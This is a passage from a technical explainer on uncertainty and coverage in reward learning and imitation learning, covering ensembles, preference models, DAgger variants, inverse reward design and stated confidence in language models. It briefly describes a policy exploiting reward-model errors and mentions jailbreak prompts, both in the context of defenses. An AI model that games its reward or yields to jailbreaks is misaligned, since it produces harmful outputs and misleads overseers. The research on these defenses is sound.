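Suppose one reward model gives two answers rewards of 3 and 1, and another gives them 103 and 101. Both predict that people will choose the first answer 88% of the time, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards. Yet the standard deviation of the first answer's reward across the two models is about 71. Subtracting each model's average reward leaves both with rewards of 1 and −1, which reduces the standard deviation to zero.

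*RewardUQ* describes this step as crucial and often overlooked. It adds a training penalty proportional to (r(A) + r(B))² for each pair, which pushes the two rewards toward opposite sides of zero. For language models, this works better than subtracting one overall average, because people compare answers to the same prompt, so each reward model can add a different constant for every prompt and still fit the data equally well.

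After centering, u gives a range for each reward, from r − βu to r + βu, where β sets how cautious the range is. Suppose two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, both have u = 0.5, and β is 2. The gap between the rewards could then be anything from −1 to 3, so the chance that people prefer the first answer lies between 27% and 95%, compared with a single estimate of 73% using the rewards alone.

### When a predicted variance means something else

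Some reward models output their own variance, which is easy to mistake for the spread of an ensemble. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) designed such models in *Distributional Preference Learning* to detect hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgments but isn't an input to the reward model. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Income isn't an input to the reward model, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which harms the students who need it.

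Their mean-and-variance model gives each answer a Gaussian distribution of values, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Contradictory judgments about an answer push its σ up. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. In models trained on one half, differences between answers explained 89% (helpfulness) or 77% (harmlessness) of the variation in value. In a model trained on both halves the share fell to 53%, although nothing in the input marked which pairs came from which half.

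The extra information can help against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to draw harmful answers out of a chatbot. A variant of the model that outputs a full range of values for each answer rated the harmful answer higher on 32% of jailbreak prompts when it compared answers by average value, and on 13% when it compared them by the value at the lowest 1% of each range. Its accuracy on harmless prompts stayed the same.

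But this variance measures disagreement, and Siththaranjan and colleagues state that it does not model uncertainty from limited data. It would remain even with infinite data, and it can be small where data is missing. For example, if no training pair requires a choice between accuracy and length, nothing in training raises σ for a short, accurate answer.

Heiss and colleagues illustrate the difference with doctors. Several doctors may each say that they are too unsure to make a diagnosis, or each may confidently give a different one. The average prediction can be the same in both situations, so a method that averages first and then corrects the confidence treats them alike. Heiss and colleagues correct the two parts separately. If f_m is a member's vector of raw scores and f̄ the ensemble's average, they replace f_m with

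((1 − c₂) f̄ + c₂ f_m) / c₁.

A larger c₁ lowers the confidence of every model in the ensemble, and a larger c₂ increases the differences between models. Both are fitted to held-out data. On text classification, an ensemble of five models corrected this way could outperform an ensemble of up to 50 with the usual correction.

In the tank example this would not help. All members give the same scores on held-out pictures from the original two days, so f_m equals f̄ and c₂ drops out of the formula. Any value of c₂ fits equally well, so the held-out data can't determine how far apart the members should be on an American tank in sunshine.

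Ian Osband and colleagues take another approach with epistemic neural networks, which receive a random number alongside the ordinary input. Each value of the random number acts like one member of an ensemble, and holding it fixed over several inputs gives a joint prediction for all of them. Joint predictions can distinguish cases that look the same when pictures are predicted one at a time. Suppose two pictures each have a 50% chance of being labeled "Soviet". If they are so blurred that each label is a separate coin flip, the chance that both are labeled "Soviet" is 25%. If they clearly show American tanks in sunshine, and the type and brightness rules are equally likely, the chance is 50%, because one rule decides both labels.

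### Choosing what to label

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the first large use of ensemble disagreement to choose preference queries. They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Three reward predictors, each trained on its own random resample of the choices, predicted which clip in a pair the person would prefer. The system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed people those on which the predictions varied most. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

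Christiano and colleagues called this selection rule a crude approximation and found that it made results worse on some tasks. They wrote that a learner would ideally pick queries by the expected value of the information. A common measure of that information is expected information gain, which uses entropy (H), a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0.

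Let θ be the unknown reward model and y the person's answer to a query. The aim is to reduce the entropy of θ as much as possible on average, so the gain is H(θ) minus the average of H(θ | y) over the possible answers. Calculating this directly means updating the whole distribution over reward models for each answer to each candidate query. There is a shortcut, because the gain equals H(θ) + H(y) − H(θ, y), which treats θ and y alike. Exchanging their roles gives

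gain = H(y) − average over θ of H(y | θ).

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the right reward model. Their difference is the epistemic part, which a learner can estimate using only a sample of models and their predictions.

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under one, people reward only accuracy, and under the other, only length, both at two points per unit. The percentages below are the chances that a person picks the first answer.

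| Query | Accuracy hypothesis | Length hypothesis | Average | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and accurate, or longer and less accurate | 88% | 12% | 50% | 0.47 bits |
| Long and accurate, or shorter and less accurate | 88% | 88% | 88% | 0 |
| Two answers equal in accuracy and length | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

In the first row, the average prediction of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit and each hypothesis's prediction has an entropy of 0.53 bits, a difference of 0.47 bits. Calculating the fall in the entropy of θ directly gives the same result, because either answer would raise the probability of one hypothesis to 88% and reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0.53. A learner that asked about any prediction near 50% would rate the first and third queries equally, although it would learn nothing from the third.

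Choosing by variance across models also avoids the third query, but variance is a less exact measure of information. Suppose two equally likely models predict 99% and 61% for one query, and 69% and 31% for another. The variance is the same for both queries, but the expected information gain is 0.20 bits for the first and 0.11 for the second. The first gains more because it could produce an answer to which one model gives only a 1% probability.

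Sampling more models improves the estimate, but training an ensemble of hundreds takes a lot of computation. Zhou and Biyik therefore let the weights vary in only a few directions. They keep a Gaussian distribution over positions along those directions and update it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. They can then draw as many reward models from the distribution as they like without training each one separately.

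### Caution about uncertain rewards

A model trained against a reward model learns to produce whatever scores highest, including outputs that the reward model scores too high by mistake. One defense is to replace the reward r with r − βu, where u is the estimated uncertainty and β sets the size of the penalty. With β = 1, an answer with reward 3 and uncertainty 2 scores 1, so it ranks below an answer with reward 2 and uncertainty 0.3, which scores 1.7. Some teams instead drop uncertain examples from training. Both defenses depend on u being high where the reward is wrong. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), the variance of a five-member ensemble was higher for a wrong prediction than for a right one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random ranking.

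The same caution can apply to a reward that a person wrote by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the reward literally drives straight through any lava it later meets.

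Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants in the world she had in mind. They assume that she probably chose a reward that leads to good behavior there. If w* is the true reward and w̃ the written one,

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × the average true reward of the behavior that w̃ produces in the training world).

Here β stands for how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns the formula into a distribution over true rewards. No route in the training world crosses lava, so the true weight on lava has no effect on the formula. The evidence therefore narrows the range of likely weights for dirt and grass but leaves the weight on lava as uncertain as it was at the start.

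To use this uncertainty, the robot has to consider more than the average outcome when it plans. Suppose each step costs 1 point, a short route through one square of lava takes 5 steps, and a detour takes 8. The robot considers three equally likely weights for lava, −10, 0 and +10. The short route is then worth −15, −5 or +5, which averages −5, so a robot that maximizes the average still prefers it to the detour at −8. A robot that compares worst cases takes the detour, because −8 is better than −15.

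Worst-case planning brings back the problem of arbitrary constants. Suppose one candidate reward gives action A 5 points and action B 4, while another gives A 0 and B 1. B has the better worst case, 1 point against 0. Adding 10 to all of the second candidate's rewards doesn't change how the actions rank under it, but now A has the better worst case, 5 points against 4. Rewards therefore need a common reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results by measuring each reward against what the robot would have collected in the training world.

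They also built a version of the problem closely resembling the tank story. Two sensors give matching readings of the terrain throughout training, but later one reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. Alice's reward happens to rely on the sensor that reads lava as the target. A reward based on the other sensor would have produced the same behavior in training, so the robot gives it equal weight and heads for a square that both sensors read as the target. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements per square, and it still mostly avoided the lava. It did worse when Alice defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes labeled lava as the target.

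Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and they expect the fix to depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions. The method also requires the prior to include a reasonable approximation of the true reward, which is a version of realizability. If the robot described terrain by color values and considered only rewards that are linear in them, probably none of its candidates would be close to the true reward.

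### Handing over control

A learner that copies a person's actions can hand over control when it is uncertain. Demonstrations rarely cover the situations that the learner's mistakes lead to. An expert driver rarely drifts toward the edge of the road, so recordings of the expert contain few examples of how to recover.

DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011, lets the learner do part of the driving while the expert gives the right action for every situation. The learner then retrains on all the data so far. Labeling every situation takes a lot of the expert's time. Zhang and Cho (2016) note in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that human experts also label poorly while the learner is steering, because people drive badly when the car doesn't respond to them.

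SafeDAgger, a version of DAgger, trains a second network to predict whether the learner's action will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. When the network predicts a larger difference, the expert takes over, and only those situations are added to the training data. In a car-racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed far fewer expert labels than DAgger, and its learner completed more laps without a crash.

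Menda and colleagues objected that a fixed limit on how far the learner may deviate from the expert is wrong in most places, since even a slight deviation can be fatal near a wall and a large one is harmless in open space. Their EnsembleDAgger therefore adds a second condition. The learner acts only if its action is close to the expert's and the variance across an ensemble of learners is below a threshold χ. They assume that experts stay away from danger, which would make unfamiliar situations likely to be dangerous.

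They tested the two conditions separately on a simulated pendulum. The variance condition let the learner act in a region around situations the expert had labeled. The deviation condition also let it act in scattered places, some dangerous, where its action matched the expert's by chance. On a simulated running robot, the variance condition trained a better learner for the same loss of performance during training.

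The assumption about experts fails where a task requires getting close to failure. A robot that threads a ring over a cylinder has to pass through a tight spot every time, so the spot is familiar but still risky. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) hands control to a person when either of two numbers is too high. One is novelty, again measured as the variance across an ensemble. The other is risk, which is 1 minus the estimated chance of reaching the goal from the current position, with later success counting for less. The person states how often they are willing to be interrupted, for example on 1% of steps, and the system sets each threshold so that 1% of the situations visited so far exceed it.

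Setting thresholds this way requires only that the scores rank situations well, so it avoids the problem that the size of an ensemble's spread is partly arbitrary. But it can't show whether 1% is enough.

In the ring task, the robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 24 for SafeDAgger and 57 for a version in which the person decided when to step in. A version that used only novelty or only risk succeeded in 49. During training, ThriftyDAgger interrupted people 0.9 times per successful attempt, compared with 3.9 for SafeDAgger, but each interruption lasted longer, and people performed about twice as many actions in total. In another study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. They averaged 9.2 completed ring tasks with ThriftyDAgger and at most 5.1 with the alternatives.

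### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

A score that is good at finding ambiguous inputs can be poor at finding unfamiliar ones, and vice versa. A network trained to read handwritten digits will usually split its probabilities between 3 and 8 when it sees a shape halfway between them, so a threshold on those probabilities catches most ambiguous digits. The threshold is less reliable for a picture of a shoe, which the network may process much like some digit and label with confidence. A detector that measures how far an input is from the training images will usually catch the shoe, but it will miss the ambiguous digit if the training set contained similar shapes.

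The variance in EnsembleDAgger has the second weakness. Menda and colleagues assume that the expert mostly has one preferred action in each situation. Suppose that drivers approaching a tree swerve left half the time and right half the time. A network trained to minimize squared error learns the average, which is to drive straight. With enough demonstrations, every member of the ensemble learns the same average, so the variance is low and the learner keeps control as it heads for the tree. The limit on deviation would stop it, but only if an expert is there to show which way to swerve.

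## The case for measuring what the data covers

Some researchers conclude that a model's confidence is the wrong thing to measure, because ensemble members that start too much alike agree even where data is missing, and a single network can be 99% confident for reasons unrelated to its intended task. They treat thin supervision as a property of the data. For example, a set of tank photographs that includes no American tanks in sunshine has that gap before anyone trains a classifier on it. These researchers look for such gaps by comparing the training data with the cases in which the learner will have to act. Coverage is how well the two match.

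An engineer can check coverage before training starts, and a poor result shows which examples are missing. The calculation doesn't use the model's confidence, so overconfidence doesn't affect the result.

### Coverage as a ratio

In preference training, let μ(y|x) be the probability that the source of the training data gives answer y to prompt x, and let π(y|x) be the probability that a policy gives the same answer. The usual measure of how well the data covers the policy is

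C(π) = the largest value of π(y|x) / μ(y|x) over all prompts and answers.

A lower ratio C(π) is better because the average squared error under a new policy is at most C(π) times the average on the data. Suppose a certain kind of short, accurate answer makes up 1% of the data, and the new policy always answers that way. The ratio is then 100. If a reward model's squared error averages 0.04 over the data, all of that error could fall on those answers, where it would average 4. The rewards there would typically be off by 2 points, enough to turn an even choice into an 88% preference. If the data has no such answers, the ratio is infinite, and a low error on the data puts no limit on the error under the new policy.

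*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares conditions that differ in which policies the data must cover. Global coverage requires a low ratio for every possible policy, while single-policy coverage requires it only for the best one. Local coverage lies between the two and requires it for all policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy, which is the model before preference training. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two policies' probabilities.

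Global coverage is almost impossible to achieve for language. A policy could always give the answer that is rarest in the data, so the global ratio is at least the number of possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers.

### Coverage by feature

When answers share features, feedback on one is also informative about the others, which makes the requirement much easier to meet. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It describes a dataset by the differences between the features of compared answers, collected in the same kind of matrix that a Bayesian linear head uses.

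Suppose a dataset scores answers on accuracy, length and politeness, and the two answers in each comparison differ by one unit on only one of these features. They differ in accuracy in 100 comparisons, in length in one and in politeness in none. With a regularizer λ of 1, the matrix H = λI + Σ d dᵀ has 101, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The uncertainty about each feature's weight is 1 divided by the square root of its diagonal entry.

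| Feature | Comparisons | Entry in H | Uncertainty | Uncertainty after 10 more comparisons on this feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100 | 101 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Length | 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Politeness | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The calculation uses the pairs that people compared, not which answers they chose. It also shows where new labels would help. Ten more comparisons on accuracy would change almost nothing, while ten on politeness would remove most of the uncertainty about politeness. If two answers differ by one unit on both accuracy and politeness, the uncertainty about which is better is still about 1, because the 100 comparisons on accuracy don't make up for the missing comparisons on politeness.

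Features can also fill gaps that make the ratio infinite. Song and colleagues consider three answers with features [1, 0], [½, ½] and [0, 1], which the reference policy gives equally often. Suppose the data compares only the second and third, and people prefer the second. The first answer differs from the second by [½, −½], just as the second differs from the third, so a linear reward must rank the first highest. If training raises the policy's first weight by one and lowers its second by one, the probabilities go from 33% each to 67%, 24% and 9%. The policy now favors an answer that nobody compared, and gives the preferred answer less often. This is correct if the features are right, but if people like the second answer because it is a compromise, the policy is wrong and the matrix doesn't show the error.

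### Pessimism about thinly covered answers

A learner with a fixed dataset can respond to poor coverage with the same penalty that some teams apply to uncertain rewards. It would then score each answer r̂ − βu, where r̂ is the answer's estimated reward, u is the uncertainty of that estimate, and β sets the size of the penalty. Researchers call this pessimism. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) describes it as flipping the sign of the exploration bonus, which a learner that can collect more data adds to uncertain actions so that it will learn about them.

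Suppose a reward model gives three answers scores of 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6, based on accuracy, length and politeness respectively. The third answer ranks first, although no comparison of politeness supports its lead. With β = 1 and the uncertainties in the table, the pessimistic scores are 1.90, 1.79 and 1.60, so the order reverses.

A short argument shows why this helps. Assume that every true reward r is within βu of its estimate. Let a be the answer with the highest pessimistic score and b the truly best answer. Then

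r(a) ≥ r̂(a) − βu(a) ≥ r̂(b) − βu(b) ≥ r(b) − 2βu(b).

The loss from choosing a is therefore at most 2βu(b), which depends only on how well the data covers the best answer, so single-policy coverage is enough. If the learner instead picks the answer with the highest r̂, the bound becomes βu(a) + βu(b), and u(a) can be large because the learner may choose an answer the data barely covers.

Zhu and colleagues prove that under suitable coverage, a pessimistic learner's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They also construct problems in which a learner that simply maximizes the most likely reward has an average loss of at least 0.1, however large n is. This can happen when people compare answers A and B thousands of times but compare C with B only once. If C wins 27% of such comparisons, it has a 27% chance of winning this one. Its most likely reward is then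 as high as the model allows, and more comparisons of A and B don't correct that overestimate.

Pessimism avoids gaps in the data without reporting them, so a person who sees only the policy's cautious answers won't learn that nobody labeled the alternatives. To report the gaps, the engineer has to show u to someone or use it to choose the next question.

### Offline and online preference training

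Song and colleagues used coverage to explain why two standard ways of training on preferences give different results. Both try to maximize reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores new answers that the policy generates during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) treats β·ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as the reward, where π_ref is the reference policy, and adjusts the policy π so that these rewards predict people's choices in the dataset. It needs no separate reward model and no new answers.

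Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage. Suppose the reference policy gives answers 1 and 2 half the time each and never gives answer 3, and the ideal policy gives them 60%, 40% and 0% of the time. A policy that gives them 54%, 36% and 10% of the time has the same ratio between the first two answers, so its DPO loss is the same as the ideal policy's. But it sometimes gives answer 3, which the reference policy never does, so the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity. They also show that such failures remain possible even when DPO's implied rewards are nearly exact on the data. Real language models give every answer some probability, so in practice the divergence is large rather than infinite.

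Local coverage is enough for RLHF if the reward model's outputs stay between −R′ and R′. The policy starts with no KL penalty and can gain at most 2R′ in reward by changing, so the best policy has a KL divergence of at most 2R′/β from the starting policy, where β is the weight on the KL penalty. Local coverage requires the data to cover policies within that limit. The loss in performance is then at most proportional to the local coverage ratio times the reward model's typical error on the data.

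The local ratio is always finite but can be huge. A policy can give an answer 1% of the time when the reference policy gives it about once in two million times, and the KL divergence can still be only 0.1. Song and colleagues therefore conjecture that the KL penalty is too weak to act as pessimism, and that single-policy coverage is not enough for ordinary RLHF. Zhu and colleagues had suggested that this kind of regularization could supply pessimism. An earlier algorithm with explicit pessimism works under single-policy coverage, but it takes too much computation for language models.

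The new answers that the policy generates during RLHF come with no new human labels. They only show how far the policy has moved, and Song and colleagues tested whether that information alone would improve DPO. Their method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty measured on answers from the current policy. In a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 51% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49.

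Coverage can also improve during training if each round brings new labels. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes DPO in which the current policy writes each new batch of answers for labeling. It defines coverage as the smallest C such that, in every direction of feature space, the target policy's answers have at most C times the variance of the answers in the data. This C never exceeds the density ratio and can be much smaller. If the first batch is large enough, training on it moves the policy closer to the target, so the policy's next batch of answers covers the target better and is more informative.

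A learner with only the original data needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case to get within a distance ε of the target weights. With fresh batches, it needs roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C·ln(R/ε), where R limits how far away the target can be. If C is 10,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, the learner needs a million comparisons with only the original data and about 39,000 with fresh batches, ignoring constants. The first batch must still have about C comparisons, so it has to be larger when coverage is poor.

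Choosing pairs by their features can remove that drawback. Kim and colleagues prove that two rounds are enough if half of each batch comes from a design computed in advance to keep the largest uncertainty low. In the three-feature example, dividing the same 101 comparisons evenly would make every uncertainty about 0.17.

In a test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, three rounds of fresh sampling raised the length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 32% to 45%, compared with 41% for three passes over fixed data. A reward model supplied the labels, whereas the theorem assumes labels that follow the true preferences. If the reward model's labels are wrong, better coverage only brings the policy closer to the preferences those labels reflect.

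### Coverage principles from 2025

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to pretraining, before anyone has collected preferences, in *The Coverage Principle*. They ask whether a model gives good answers enough probability for later training to find them. If a correct answer has a probability of one in 1,000, a hundred samples will include it about 10% of the time and 10,000 samples almost always. Their coverage profile is the share of answers from the data distribution that are at least N times as probable under that distribution as under the model. They prove that a small share is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to work, where a model writes N answers and a checker keeps the best.

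The usual training loss is an average, so it can hide these rare failures. In a graph-reasoning task, the model's average fit to the data kept improving during training, while its coverage sometimes got worse. But Chen and colleagues assume that the data covers the task and that some model in the class matches the data exactly, which is another form of realizability. They also point out that we usually can't compute the profile, because we don't know how probable each answer was under the process that produced the data, unless the data came from a teacher model whose probabilities are available. In other cases, they use substitutes for the profile to choose between versions of a model.

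A second project, *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025), defines coverage so that a program can compute it from the dataset alone. The method looks for parts of inputs that have the same effect. Suppose "Ann's boss" and "Bob's neighbor" are both Carol, but the learner sees only questions and answers. If both phrases give the same answer to "birthday?", the learner has some evidence that they are interchangeable. If it has also seen the phone number of Ann's boss, it can infer the phone number of Bob's neighbor. A new question is covered if such substitutions connect it to a question in the training set. The number of contexts in which the two phrases give the same answer, k, measures how strong the evidence is.

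Chang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on 10,000 examples of a two-step task with 50 tokens. The models learned questions with high k sooner and better than those with low k. Their accuracy on uncovered questions stayed at chance, about 2%, however long training lasted. The amount of data needed for full accuracy grew with the number of tokens at nearly the same rate in models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. This is good evidence that measuring the data can predict which answers to trust.

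The tasks used random mappings, so only substitution could produce a right answer. On ordinary text, a model may also use general rules, so its answer to a question outside this kind of coverage isn't necessarily a guess. Coverage also wasn't always sufficient. When one input affected the answer through two routes, ordinary training fell short of full accuracy even when the training data included nearly all the possible combinations. Chang and colleagues reached 96% accuracy after 36,000 passes over the data.

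### Finding what a teacher neglected

A person teaching a robot may attend to some features and neglect others, and a count of demonstrations won't show which. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the variation between demonstrations to find the neglected features. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep the cup upright every time but pass a laptop at very different distances. This suggests that the person was controlling the cup's angle but not its distance from the laptop.

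Variation has opposite meanings in preference data and demonstrations. If an engineer picks two answers that differ in length, we can learn about a person's preference for length from which one they choose. In a demonstration, the person chooses the path, and inconsistent choices reveal little about what they want.

Merker and colleagues give each feature i a reward weight θ_i and an attention level β_i. If φ_i(τ) is the total of feature i along a path τ,

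P(τ) ∝ exp( Σ β_i θ_i φ_i(τ) ).

Only the product of β_i and θ_i affects the path. A person who doesn't care about the laptop has θ_i = 0, and a person who cares but is busy with the cup has β_i = 0. Both produce the same demonstrations, so no analysis of the demonstrations can tell them apart.

The robot can still find the features that nobody was controlling:

1. It simulates demonstrators who attend to different sets of features, and records how much each feature varies when they attend to it and when they don't.
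2. It measures the variance of each feature in the person's demonstrations.
3. It uses Bayes' rule to compare every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable. For instance, if the observed laptop variance is four times as likely under neglect as under attention, and both were equally likely beforehand, the probability of neglect is 80%.
4. It names the features in a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations that focus on them.
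5. It relearns the reward, giving the first demonstrations little influence on the neglected features and the new ones a lot.

Four features have 16 possible sets and eight have 256, so a language model first removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup past a laptop and a person. It received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more. The method generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features did, and came close to a version that was given the missing features. Neglecting the cup's height above the table did little harm, because paths that were good on the other three features happened to be good on height too.

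Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, showed its current behavior first, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The reward rose by an average of 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its behavior first. The scale runs from the worst available path to the best, so the gain was about 2% of the range.

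The experimenters chose the missing feature and the robot always named it correctly, so the study did not test whether a robot can detect a missing feature. The gain also depended on the special weights in step 5. When Merker and colleagues weighted all demonstrations equally, naming the feature gave −0.017, no better than the other conditions. When they applied the special weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Much of the benefit seems to come from knowing which feature the new demonstrations are about.

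People mostly reported emphasizing the feature the robot named, whereas after watching the robot they often misjudged what was missing. But they understood the request differently. When the robot named distance to the person, the standard deviation of that distance across participants rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099. Merker and colleagues think some participants demonstrated a safe working distance while others stayed as far away as possible. A robot that pooled demonstrations from several such teachers could flag the feature again because they had all attended to it, but in different ways.

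### Asking with pairs of paths

Asking for more demonstrations sends a person back to a task they have already struggled with. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up to that work, the robot instead shows the person two paths and asks which is better. It keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards its estimates for neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then picks pairs of paths by expected information gain. Since nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, the paths in each pair tend to differ in those.

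Across 20 simulated combinations of scene and neglected features, this method beat standard active preference learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one combination. The standard method treats neglected features as ones the person doesn't care about, so it starts from a misleading estimate and must use its first questions to correct it. But if the new method wrongly flags a well-taught feature, it discards a good estimate and has to learn that feature's weight again.

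Another 12 people answered ten questions in each of two tasks under every condition. Both the corrected starting estimate and a sentence naming the neglected feature significantly improved the learned reward, and using the two together helped most. Naming the feature also made questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But the robot again had the correct list of neglected features, and a simulated teacher supplied the initial demonstrations in this study.

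Focusing on one feature can eventually hurt performance. In simulations with a single neglected feature, the named-feature version improved at first and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they haven't tested when to do so.

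### Whose features, and whose indifference

Most practical measures of coverage, like a Bayesian linear head, can only detect gaps in the features they are given. For language models, Zhu and colleagues note that these features usually come from the pretrained model with its last layer removed. The measurement therefore depends on the model, and two engineers with the same preference data but different base models could measure different coverage. The density ratio avoids this dependence, but it is usually impossible to compute and is enormous for most policies of interest.

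Checking features one at a time can also miss the tank problem. If the laptop always sits beside the person, a teacher who avoids only the person will keep a steady distance from both. Both variances are then low, so the test indicates that the teacher attended to both. When the laptop later moves across the table, the test does not prompt the robot to ask. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the variances are independent, although features are often correlated. A full matrix like H handles this case better because it records that the two distances never varied separately.

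Low variance can also come from the setting. If the laptop is always in a far corner, every path passes it at about the same distance. Simulations in the same setting would show low variance with or without attention, so the evidence would favor neither explanation and the outcome would depend on the prior.

That prior largely determines how the robot treats indifference. The language model predicts what a typical person would care about, and the robot doesn't ask about anything the model rules out. This avoids needless questions about the bowl on the table, but it also means the robot won't ask a user who is severely allergic to what is in the bowl. Neither user study tested the distinction between indifference and neglect, since the experimenters told participants to care about all four features. Asking a user to focus on the laptop may not reveal whether they care about it, because a person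 who doesn't care will probably still demonstrate something. Merker and colleagues propose that the robot first ask whether the feature matters, and only then ask for demonstrations.

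## The case for training language models to say when they are unsure

Soares feared that a learning system might spend a week asking about wind patterns. A language model is unlikely to do this because it has learned what people care about from a vast amount of text. Merker and colleagues relied on this knowledge when they had a language model remove features that a typical person would find irrelevant. Ensembles and coverage measures can flag a case as doubtful, but they don't show which doubts a person would consider worth raising.

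Researchers who take this view conclude that having the model write a report of its doubt is the way to get one with the least computation. The report can be a statement of how confident the model is or a question about what is missing. It takes a sentence of output instead of several trained models, and a person can read it without knowing any statistics. The main difficulty is getting the model to write that sentence when, and only when, it should.

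### Gaps in the request and gaps in training

The request "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" is underspecified because the answer varies by country and the question doesn't name one. A careful reader or a model can detect this from the prompt.

Training can also leave a gap, as in the earlier example where the more accurate answer in every preference pair was also the longer one. Suppose a user then asks a clear and complete question, which the model could answer briefly and accurately or at length and less accurately. Nobody compared these two kinds of answer during training, and the model can't look through its training data when it answers.

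A formula from the position paper on language model agents by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci helps to separate the two. If x is the prompt, y the output and t a task that the user may have in mind, then

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | t) · P(t | x), summed over the possible tasks.

Doubt about the request is a spread in P(t | x), the probability of each possible task given the request, and clarifying questions narrow it. Doubt about training concerns P(y | t), the model's behavior once the task is clear, and the formula takes that term as given. A model can therefore be very good at detecting the first kind of doubt but unable to detect the second.

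### Early work on stated confidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested two kinds of self-evaluation. In the first, the model answered a question and then gave the probability that its answer was true. In the second, a model given extra training predicted from the question alone whether it knew the answer. Large models did well at both, but their predictions in the second were poorly calibrated on new types of task.

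Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, in words or percentages, alongside its answers to arithmetic problems. The stated confidence was well calibrated and stayed moderately so on different problems, though later training that rewards answers can undo this. Work like this measures a model's doubt about facts or sums. That doubt also depends on training, but it is about what the model knows, not about what people want it to do when its training feedback leaves that unsettled.

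Alex Tamkin and colleagues came closer to the tank problem in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022). Their prompts contained labeled sentences that fit two possible rules, such as one about whether the subject was a human or an animal and another about whether the scene was indoors or outdoors. Large models trained with human feedback found the intended rule about as well as people did, or better. The examples were in the prompt, so the doubt was about the request. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), by Belinda Li, Tamkin and colleagues, also dealt with doubt about the request. A model interviewed users before predicting their choices, and the interviews were often more informative than prompts or labels that the users wrote themselves.

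### Recognizing ambiguity without asking

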